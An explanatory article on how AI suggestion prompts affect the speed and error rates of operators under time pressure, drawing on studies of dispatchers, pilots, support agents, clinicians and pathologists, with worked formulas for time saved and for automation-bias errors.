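# AI suggestion prompts for operators under time pressure: effects on speed and error

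## How a suggestion prompt divides work between software and operator

A suggestion prompt is a message in which software proposes an action or judgment that a person can accept or dismiss. That person, the operator, runs a live system or service and has seconds or minutes to decide. Operators who work with such prompts include emergency dispatchers, air traffic controllers, power grid engineers, hospital doctors and programmers who supervise coding agents. Organisations install the software because they expect faster work and fewer mistakes. But a prompt takes time to deal with, and a wrong prompt can lead an operator away from the right decision.

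In a hypothetical emergency call, a dispatcher is typing an address while the caller describes a man who has collapsed, and "possible cardiac arrest" appears at the edge of the screen. The software has taken over the first guess at what is wrong with the man, but it has given the dispatcher six small tasks: notice the message, read it, check it against what the caller is saying (perhaps by asking again whether the man's chest is moving), decide whether to believe it, click to accept or dismiss it, and return to the half-typed address. The software can record the click, but not whether the dispatcher checked anything first. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of software with this purpose.

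### Consent, veto and options

In a consent design, the software acts only after the operator approves. In a veto design, it acts unless the operator stops it, often within a time limit. In an options design, it shows several possible actions and their effects, and the operator chooses among them.

Consent and veto can look almost identical on a screen, but if the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead under veto but not under consent. The choice of default matters a good deal because an operator with two other calls waiting often does nothing.

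GridOptions, a tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage power grid, is an example of the options design. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that it gives engineers evidence for and against a range of actions, while most tools give one recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection, but it also gives engineers more to read.

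Researchers usually classify these designs on a scale that comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation, from work that a person does entirely by hand to work that a computer does without regard to the person. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Most researchers now use a shortened list, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The three designs fall in the lower and middle part of that list.

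| Level | What the computer does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual work |
| 2 | Lists all the alternatives | Options |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Options |
| 4 | Proposes one action, which the operator carries out | Advice only |
| 5 | Proposes one action and carries it out on approval | Consent |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it in time | Veto |
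| 7 to 10 | Acts first, then informs the operator always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9), or ignores the operator altogether (10) | No prompt before the action |

The cardiac arrest alert belongs at level 4 because the dispatcher still has to take any action that follows. A hard stop is a warning that blocks the operator from continuing until some condition is met. It does not fit anywhere on the list, because the operator starts the action and the software delays it.

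The short list changes the original wording of level 6. It gives the human "a restricted time to veto", whereas in the original, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". A veto is nearly as good as consent when the operator has plenty of time, but with only a few seconds and another call on the line, it is closer to level 7, where the operator learns of the action afterwards. Johnson and colleagues also notice that the original diagram for level 6 has no stop function, although the description requires one.

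The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". One emergency call contains dozens of such steps, and a dispatch system may work at a different level for each. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem in 2000 by separating four stages of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level. The cardiac arrest software automates much of the first two stages (it picks up the call and estimates what is wrong) and leaves the decision and the action to the dispatcher. An options design goes a little further and helps prepare the decision. Consent and veto designs automate all four stages, leaving the operator only to approve or block the software's decision before it is carried out.

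Johnson and colleagues give a good reason not to read the levels as a scale of how much control the operator keeps. If software filters the options and the operator has no other way to learn what they were, the software at level 3 may have more power than you would expect from its low number. An operator who chooses freely among three bad reroutes has less control than one who can reject a single proposal and work out a better route by hand.

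### Wrong advice and false alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on laboratory experiments. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without verifying it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a dispatcher might send the wrong kind of help because the screen proposed it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software failed to detect it, as when a dispatcher overlooks a cardiac arrest because no alert appeared.

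Definitions of automation bias differ slightly in where they put the fault. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who call it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the person does not look. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people who rely too much on the output and discount contradictory evidence, which they may have seen. The difference matters in practice because putting the evidence next to the prompt may help an operator who did not look, but will do much less for one who looked and believed the machine anyway. Time pressure probably makes the failure to look more common. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that complacency about automation arises when manual tasks compete with the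 automated one for the operator's attention, which is normal at a dispatch desk.

Three measures describe how accurate alerts are. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the software flags. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. Operators experience only this last measure directly, because they see alerts one at a time and find out whether each was right.

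An accurate model can have a very low positive predictive value if the event it detects is rare. In an invented example, a call centre takes 10,000 calls, 50 of which concern a cardiac arrest, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The software flags 45 of the 50 arrests, but it also flags 2% of the other 9,950 calls, or 199 false alerts. Dispatchers therefore see 244 alerts, of which 45 are true, giving a positive predictive value of 18%. The software still classifies 98% of all calls correctly. Software that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% correctly, so overall accuracy is nearly useless as a guide here.

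Human dispatchers working without software can also have a low positive predictive value despite high specificity. The systematic review *The accuracy of medical dispatch* includes a study with a sensitivity of 75.9% for cardiac arrest, a specificity of 98.6% and a positive predictive value of only 26.8%. In *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, English call handlers recognised 134 of 184 cardiac arrests among 39,136 dispatches and raised 74 false alarms, so about 64% of their positive identifications were correct. Their sensitivity was slightly lower than in the other study, at 72.8%, but their positive predictive value was higher because they raised few false alarms.

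An alert can be worthwhile even if its positive predictive value is low. If each of the 244 alerts in the invented call centre takes a dispatcher six seconds, they take about 24 minutes in total. If dispatchers on their own miss a quarter of the arrests that the software flags, the alerts bring about 11 extra arrests to their attention, at a little over two minutes of work each. Most people would gladly spend that time. But this benefit depends on dispatchers treating every alert seriously after learning that four in five are false. An override is an operator's decision to dismiss a suggestion or warning, and an operator who has overridden twenty false alerts in a row may well override a true one.

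### When a prompt saves time

Many prompts do not look for missed events. They propose to do something that the operator would otherwise do by hand, such as filling in a priority code, and then the gain in time is easy to work out. Let the manual task take T seconds, let the prompt cost o seconds to handle, and let p be the share of suggestions that the operator can use. Without the prompt the task takes T. With it, the operator always pays o, and in the share 1 − p of cases where the suggestion is no use, pays T as well. The average is o + (1 − p)T, which is less than T only if

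p × T > o.

If a task takes 20 seconds unaided (T = 20) and handling the prompt takes six (o = 6), the prompt saves time on average only if p, the share of usable suggestions, exceeds 0.3. If half the suggestions are usable, the operator saves an average of four seconds per prompt; if a fifth are, the operator loses two seconds. For a five-second task with the same o, p would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible. A better model raises p, but it can't make a six-second prompt speed up a five-second task.

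The time o has to include all six of the dispatcher's steps. The last step, finding the way back to the interrupted work, is the easiest to leave out. A trial that times only the interval between the prompt and the click will underestimate o. A correct suggestion is not usable if it arrives after the operator has done the task, while a wrong one that the operator accepts counts as time saved until someone has to repair the damage.

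### When advice lowers the error rate

Errors need a second condition. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, b the share of wrong advice that the operator follows, a the share of right advice that the operator follows, and e the operator's error rate without any advice. An operator who rejects a suggestion falls back on unaided judgment and errs at the rate e. Then

total error = wb + (1 − w)(1 − a)e + w(1 − b)e.

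The term wb covers commission errors, in which the operator followed wrong advice. The middle term covers cases where the operator rejected correct advice and then made an error. The last term covers cases where the operator rejected wrong advice but made a different error.

In this example, the numbers are again invented, with b = 0.6, a = 0.9 and e = 0.10. If 5% of the advice is wrong, total error is 0.030 + 0.0095 + 0.002, or about 4%, well under half the unaided rate. If 15% is wrong, total error is 0.090 + 0.0085 + 0.006, or about 10.5%. Software that is right 85% of the time therefore slightly increases errors among people who are right 90% of the time on their own and catch four in ten of its mistakes. The break-even point is one wrong suggestion in seven.

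A rearrangement shows why. Advice lowers the error rate only if

(1 − w)ae > wb(1 − e).

The left side represents the mistakes that right advice prevents, and the right side represents the mistakes that wrong advice causes in cases the operator would have got right. A skilled operator has a small e, so there are few mistakes to prevent and many correct decisions that wrong advice could spoil. If an operator who errs in only 2% of cases uses the better software, which gives wrong advice 5% of the time, the error rate rises to about 3.2%. The same product can therefore help a trainee and harm a veteran, unless the veteran also follows less of the wrong advice.

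The invented value of b is plausible. Participants in one of Skitka's experiments followed 3.92 of 6 wrong directives on average, or 65%. Experience seems to lower this rate without eliminating the problem, at least among the radiologists whose results *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar prompts, would raise b over a shift. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a single experiment in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

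The choice between consent and veto also enters the formula through a and b. When the operator never gets to a prompt, a veto design carries out the advice, with an error rate of w. A consent design leaves the case to be handled by hand, with an error rate of e if somebody handles it. If all errors are equally bad, veto is the better default for neglected prompts when the software errs less often than the operator, and consent is better when it errs more often. Errors are seldom equally bad, but the formula counts an ambulance sent unnecessarily the same as a missed cardiac arrest.

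The formula assumes that the operator's unaided errors are independent of the software's errors, which is probably false in most control rooms. A bad phone line or a caller who describes the symptoms strangely will tend to cause both to make errors. Suppose that, in the example with 15% wrong advice, the operator alone would fail on half of the cases that the software gets wrong, with the overall unaided error rate still at 10%. Total error then rises from 10.5% to about 12%, because the good advice now arrives mostly where the operator did not need it.

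The unaided rate e may also no longer apply once the software is installed. Skitka compared people with and without a monitoring aid on six events that the aid failed to flag. On average, people without the aid missed 0.18 of the six events, and people with it missed 2.44. An organisation that uses an error rate measured before installation in the formula will overestimate what its operators catch on their own afterwards.

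Checking affects both conditions because it adds to o and keeps b down. Suppose checking takes four of the six seconds in the earlier example. An operator who stops checking cuts o to two seconds, and the prompt then saves time once one suggestion in ten is usable. If that operator accepts everything, a and b both become 1 and the total error rate is w. With good software (w = 0.05), that means 5% error, which is only slightly more than the roughly 4% from careful use and still half the unaided rate, so it would be odd to call the operator irrational. At w = 0.15, the same habit gives 15% error. The operator usually can't tell which case applies, and w can change with a software update or a new kind of call.

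A supervisor also can't learn much from the compliance rate, the share of suggestions that operators follow, which equals (1 − w)a + wb. When the share of wrong advice rises from 5% to 15%, the careful operator's compliance rate falls only three points, from 88.5% to 85.5%, while the error rate more than doubles.

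## Typing suggestions and suggested replies in customer support

Phone keyboards suggest words, which the typist can tap or ignore. Customer support chat software may suggest a whole reply. Both are consent designs, and a bad suggestion usually wastes only a few seconds, so researchers can time them in detail with large numbers of people. That is hard to do at a dispatch desk. These studies give realistic values for o, the time it takes to handle a prompt.

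### The price of one click

Card, Moran and Newell developed the Keystroke-Level Model to predict how long a practised user takes over a routine computer task. The analyst lists every small action in the task, looks up a standard time for each and adds them up. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, gives these values:

| Action | Standard time |
|---|---|
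| Press a key | 0.28 s for an average typist, 0.12 s for an expert |
| Point at a target with the mouse | 1.1 s |
| Click the mouse button | 0.2 s |
| Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| Mental preparation | 1.2 s |

Mental preparation covers routine pauses, such as finding something on the screen or checking an entry before clicking OK, but not hard thinking.

Suppose a prompt appears while a dispatcher is halfway through typing an address, and the dispatcher has to pause three times: to find the message, to decide about it and to find their place in the address again. At 1.2 seconds each, the pauses take 3.6 seconds. Moving the hand to the mouse, pointing, clicking and moving the hand back adds 2.1 seconds, for a total of 5.7. The university handout *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* lists 1.35 seconds for each mental preparation, which raises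 the total to about 6.2. Accepting the prompt takes as long as dismissing it.

A keyboard shortcut would replace the 2.1 seconds of hand and mouse movement with one keypress, reducing the total to about 3.9 seconds. Almost all of that time is mental, so a better button can't reduce it much further. A dispatcher who ignores the prompt saves the movements but still has to look at it.

Practice reduces the time users spend thinking. Kieras advises analysts to assume fewer pauses for experienced users, partly because they can look for one thing while moving towards another. But he also notes that they skip the verification step, "sometimes making errors as a result". If the dispatcher drops the pause to decide, the prompt takes 4.5 seconds instead of 5.7, which would look like an improvement to a supervisor who measured only time.

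### Fewer keystrokes, slower typing

At 0.28 seconds a key, a typist can make about 20 keystrokes in 5.7 seconds, so clicking a suggestion with a mouse saves time on hardly any English word. Phones are better suited to suggestions because they appear just above the keys. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, cite eye-tracking work in which selecting a suggestion took up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. If so, a suggestion that completes a long word should save time.

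In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016), participants copied text on a mobile keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their estimated probability passed a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, participants needed fewer keyboard actions and liked the keyboard more, but they were slower on average.

Typists lose time mostly by looking at the suggestions. Li and Feit report that typists check the list more often than they pick from it. If a keystroke takes 0.3 seconds and a tap on a suggestion takes 0.9, a suggestion that replaces five keystrokes saves 0.6 seconds. But if the typist glances at the list three times before the right word appears, at 0.3 seconds a glance, entering the word takes 0.3 seconds longer than typing it without suggestions. The typist still makes four fewer taps, so a keystroke count would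 show an improvement even though the word took longer to enter.

*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (2020) reports a larger experiment, with 170 participants, in which word prediction saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase but added about two seconds compared with typing the word. The experiment also tested autocorrection, which is closer to a veto design. Repairing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average, yet autocorrection had no significant effect on speed, presumably because the typist can accept a correct one without doing anything.

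More accurate suggestions do not necessarily speed up typing. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, had 36 people copy phrases on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, and controlled the share of keystrokes that the suggestions could save. At 50%, for example, a user who made perfect use of the suggestions could skip 17 of the 34 keystrokes in "the rationale behind the decision". Even very accurate suggestions did not speed up typing on the desktop, because typing a word on a full keyboard takes so little time that there is almost none to save. On the tablet and phone, only the highest level of accuracy helped.

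Roy and colleagues also found that fast typists used fewer suggestions than slow ones. This weakens a result they cite from an analysis of 37,370 typists, in which using word suggestions was associated with slower typing. Some of those people may have used suggestions because they were already slow. The experiments that assigned people to a keyboard do not have this problem.

Participants in these studies were copying text, so they needed no help deciding what to write. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) instead asked people to write image captions and found that suggestions increased speed, though less for faster typists. The captions also became shorter and contained fewer words that the software had not predicted. Part of the speed gain may therefore have come from people settling for the suggested words. This would be harmless in a caption but could do harm in the notes that a dispatcher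 passes to an ambulance crew.

### Suggested replies in technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of longer suggestions, covers 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. An AI tool built on the language model GPT-3 monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could send a suggested reply, edit it or ignore it. The tool made no suggestions when it had too little training data on a topic.

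The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, only two people gave these sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. The average share of each team with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January. The gradual rollout let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent before and after access with agents who were still waiting. This comparison is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who went first. A pilot that randomly gave access to half of about 50 agents had similar results, but the researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the agents given access with all untreated agents.

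Access to the suggestions raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%, from a base of 1.97. The average chat became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved hardly changed on average.

The least skilled and newest agents gained the most. Agents in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more issues per hour, while those in the highest fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Among the most skilled agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted these agents or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. This fits the error condition, since skilled agents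 make few mistakes for advice to prevent.

On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions, within the range of 27% to 46% that the researchers cite for programmers using GitHub Copilot. The fifth of agents who followed suggestions most often in their first month gained close to 25% in productivity, and the fifth who followed them least often gained 10%. Some of this difference probably arises because agents who benefit more from suggestions have more reason to follow them, so it doesn't show that managers should push agents to follow more. The top performers also followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work declined slightly.

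### Why a long reply can pay

A click costs the same whether the suggestion contains one word or forty. Typing an average word of five letters and a space takes 6 × 0.28 = 1.68 seconds. If reading a word takes 0.25 seconds (an assumption, equal to 240 words a minute), a suggestion of n words that the agent can use with probability p saves on average

1.68pn − 0.25n − 5.7 seconds.

At an acceptance rate of p = 0.38, each suggested word saves about 0.39 seconds on average, so a reply needs 15 words to make up for the fixed delay of 5.7 seconds. A one-word suggestion loses more than five seconds on average. A 30-word reply saves about six, even though the agent rejects most such replies. If p falls below about 0.15, reading takes more time than it saves in typing, so suggestions of any length slow the agent down.

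However, faster typing can't explain the whole gain in technical support. If each suggestion saves six seconds, an agent would need 37 of them in one chat to save 3.7 minutes. Faster diagnosis is the more plausible source. An agent who doesn't know why a customer's payroll has failed may search for ten minutes, and a suggestion that gives the likely cause can remove most of that time. The manual time T then includes working out the answer as well as typing it. T is much smaller for an expert who already knows the answer, which helps explain why the experts gained so little.

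Some evidence suggests that agents also learn from using the software. During outages, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than before they first had access, and the advantage grew with months of use. These estimates are noisy because outages were rare, but a calculation for each prompt would miss any such benefit.

### Reading and rejecting suggestions in live work

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2025 hospital study of clinicians answering real patients, timed reading separately from writing. Clinicians who used at least a tenth of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to read before acting, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. The draft users then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for the others. Median total time did not differ significantly, at 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without.

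Clinicians who discarded nearly all of the draft took the longest, with a median total of 171 seconds. They read for 54 seconds, about as long as those who used the draft, then wrote for 100. A rejected draft therefore seems to add about 20 seconds of reading, several times as long as the click takes. But the clinicians chose how to begin each reply and may have started from a blank page when a message was short and easy, so 20 seconds is probably too high.

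Other hospital studies also found no clear time saving. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reported longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying among 122 physicians. In the pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, staff used 20% of drafts, and neither reading nor writing time changed. Staff nevertheless reported a lower task load, much as Quinn and Zhai's participants preferred the keyboard that slowed them down. Editing may well be less tiring than writing, which has some value, but staff opinions do not show whether a prompt saves time.

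The low rate of use explains much of this. At p = 0.20, a draft must be about 66 words long to save any time under the formula, even if the clinician can send a usable draft unchanged. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, found that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit them. Clinicians also have to check each draft against the patient's record, which takes longer than reading the draft.

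The largest randomised test, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,940 support agents on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. About half received suggestions for four weeks in early 2024. The software proposed a diagnosis and a solution, and the agent could send either with one click. Agents used suggestions in 21.5% of chats. Access to suggestions cut the time to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, a little under three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, about five seconds. Customers came back with the same problem as often as they did when agents had no access to suggestions.

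This gain is much smaller than in technical support because the work involved little diagnosis that suggestions could save. Taobao chats lasted under eight minutes on average and mostly concerned refunds, for which the company already had standard procedures. Recorded decision times averaged between 6.1 and 7.7 seconds across the five skill groups, somewhat above the Keystroke-Level Model's estimate of 5.7 seconds for a click with no reading.

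Agents were not very selective in those few seconds. They used suggestions in 22.8% of chats where the software's diagnosis matched the agent's final recorded category, and in 19.1% of chats where it did not. Ni and colleagues inferred the software's diagnosis from keywords, so some of the suggestions counted as mismatches may have been good. Even so, the gap is small given that agents could reject any suggestion without penalty.

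Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, access to the tool lowered customer ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and slightly increased repeat contacts. For these agents, using the tool was associated with more time in other chats and slower replies later in the conversation, after the suggestions had stopped. They did not take longer to decide about suggestions. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how these agents moved between customers.

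The ratings need some caution because the researchers formed the skill groups from ratings in the preceding four weeks, and people who score unusually high or low in one month tend to move back towards the average in the next. In the lowest group, the estimated benefit of access was 0.81 points, almost exactly the rise in those agents' raw ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimate therefore makes no allowance for a natural return towards the average, so the true benefit for the lowest group and the true harm for the highest may both be smaller. The slower replies are better evidence of disruption because the researchers did not use reply times to form the groups.

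Alibaba later surveyed 834 agents about when they followed suggestions, and 66.9% chose busy periods. In the trial logs, however, each additional chat an agent was handling at once lowered the chance of using a suggestion by 0.6 percentage points.

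## Wrong advice in flight simulators and pathology tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can count how often people follow wrong advice. In customer support, nobody can be sure afterwards that a suggested reply was wrong, and Ni and colleagues had to guess from keywords. The share of wrong advice that people follow is b in the error formula, and it largely determines whether an imperfect prompt does more good than harm.

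### Students with a fallible cockpit aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups on a simulated flight task: people who had a computer to monitor the instruments and recommend actions, and people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for only 10 seconds, so anyone who didn't look in time missed the event. Each student dealt with 100 events in a little over an hour.

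For half the students, an automated aid announced the events and recommended a response. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong about six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always correct. The students could have caught every mistake by glancing at the lower half of the screen.

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong directives and missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, 59% followed at least four, and 23% followed all six.

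The paper's abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That holds for the events on which the aid failed, but not for the whole session, as the average numbers of correct responses in Skitka's report show:

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
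| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other two rows. With the aid, students gave 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. Per event, that is a gain of 0.13 correct responses when the aid worked and a loss of 0.52 when it failed. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have lowered their accuracy once it failed on more than about one event in five, though they might have trusted a worse aid less.

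The students averaged 88.7, almost exactly what the aid would have scored by itself, because the mistakes they caught were nearly offset by the good advice they ignored. Having the aid didn't help them track the target more accurately than the other group, and they found the session just as hard.

Students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overtrust doesn't explain their behavior very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had stopped treating those tasks as their own.

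### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

Students who take part for course credit have little at stake. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar test of professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. The simulated flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). At one point the alerting system signalled a nonexistent engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would show a real fire.

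Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that some pilots also justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators confirming the fire that had not been present. Operators asked whether they checked a suggestion may therefore give an honest but false answer, so a log of which screens they opened would be better evidence.

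A fire warning is unusual advice because pilots have some reason to act before they investigate. A real fire gets worse in the meantime, and an airliner can fly with one engine out. The near-unanimous result should therefore not be read as the rate at which pilots accept wrong advice in general. Aviation Today cites a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. The gap suggests that the equipment changed what crews did, though whether a shutdown is a mistake depends on the state of the engine.

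Mosier summarises a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. When it did, they generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to diagnose quickly, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Time pressure had a stronger effect when the information conflicted, which is when pilots most needed to check it.

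### Tumour-cell estimates against a ten-second clock

Pathologists routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum share of tumour DNA, so if the estimate is too high, a test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting cells one by one takes too long, so pathologists usually judge by eye.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how AI advice affects estimates of tumour-cell percentage. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same data at greater length. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of laboratory staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. Each participant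 estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI advice, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images, and the page restricted what participants could do once it expired.

The researchers took a working model trained on one collection of images and applied it to images from three, so the wrong advice came from the model's own errors. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its mistakes were therefore more realistic than those of the cockpit aid, but the researchers had less control over their number and size.

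The advice helped on average. Working alone, the experts missed the true percentage by 13.6 points without a time limit and by 15.3 points with a ten-second limit. With the AI's advice, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so they were more accurate with both advice and a time limit than with neither. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the round with advice always came second.

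To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues classified each estimate of the tumour-cell share as above or below 25%, the level required for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when an expert was on the correct side of this threshold when working alone but on the wrong side when assisted by an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, switching to the AI's side of the threshold did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell.

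The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so it is not comparable to the 65% of wrong directives that students followed in Skitka's study. If, for example, the AI had contradicted a correct expert 100 times, the same 38 cases would mean that experts abandoned a correct estimate 38% of the time.

Some of the 38 may also have been unrelated to the AI. Pathologists disagree widely on this task, and a person who judges the same image twice will not always give the same number. An expert who said 23% in the first round might have said 27% two weeks later without any advice. If a second group had repeated the task without AI, the researchers could have subtracted these chance crossings.

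### Why errors can grow without becoming more frequent

The 38 overturned estimates split evenly between the two time conditions, but they were further from the truth when the clock was running:

| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average movement towards the AI in those cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |

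The last row comes from Rosbach and colleagues' first paper, which measures reliance from 0 (the expert kept the original estimate) to 1 (the expert adopted the AI's).

The count and the average error can change independently because the count depends only on whether each estimate crossed 25%, not on how far it ended up from the truth. Suppose an image has 15% tumour cells, an expert first estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 45%. If the expert moves 0.58 of the way to the AI's figure, the final estimate is 34.5%. If the expert moves 0.65 of the way, it is 36.3%. Either estimate adds one to the count because both are above 25%, but the second is further from the truth.

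This example accounts for a difference of less than two points, but the observed difference is more than eight. An extra 0.07 of movement could add that much to every estimate only if the expert's first estimate were about 120 points from the AI's, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Greater reliance on the AI is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The images or the experts may have differed between the two sets of 19.

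The difference could also be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues ran no significance test on the overturned cases because there were so few. Their averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 4 points smaller under time pressure to 21 points larger, if the cases are treated as independent. The equal counts, 19 cases with time pressure and 19 without, don't show that time pressure has no effect on how often judgments were overturned, because they are compatible with it nearly halving that frequency or nearly doubling it.

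The result for all assisted estimates has better support. Across the 28 experts, average movement towards the AI rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant but small increase. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. The experiment also set a countdown on each image, whereas an expert facing a backlog during a working day can choose which cases to hurry.

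### Warnings, training and designs that force people to think

In a second experiment in Skitka's report, reminding people to check the fallible aid made no difference to the number of wrong directives they followed. The 144 students flew the same simulation, 48 of them alone and the others in pairs. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. Having a second crew member made no difference either, although the copilots also had multiplication problems to work through.

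Training worked somewhat better. Students told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Those told they had to check it followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, taught about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids and the errors that result, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent.

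The third kind of training cut b in the error formula from 0.64 to 0.43. For the earlier hypothetical software that gives wrong advice 15% of the time, that would lower the total error rate from about 11% to 8%, so the tool would help slightly instead of doing slight harm. This calculation assumes that trained operators still accept correct advice as often as before. It also assumes that the training lasts, but the students took the test right after their instructions and a practice run.

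Making people answerable for their decisions may not reduce their errors. Mosier reported that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to create accountability experimentally, it had no significant effect on performance. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case a new reporting rule would not produce the same benefit.

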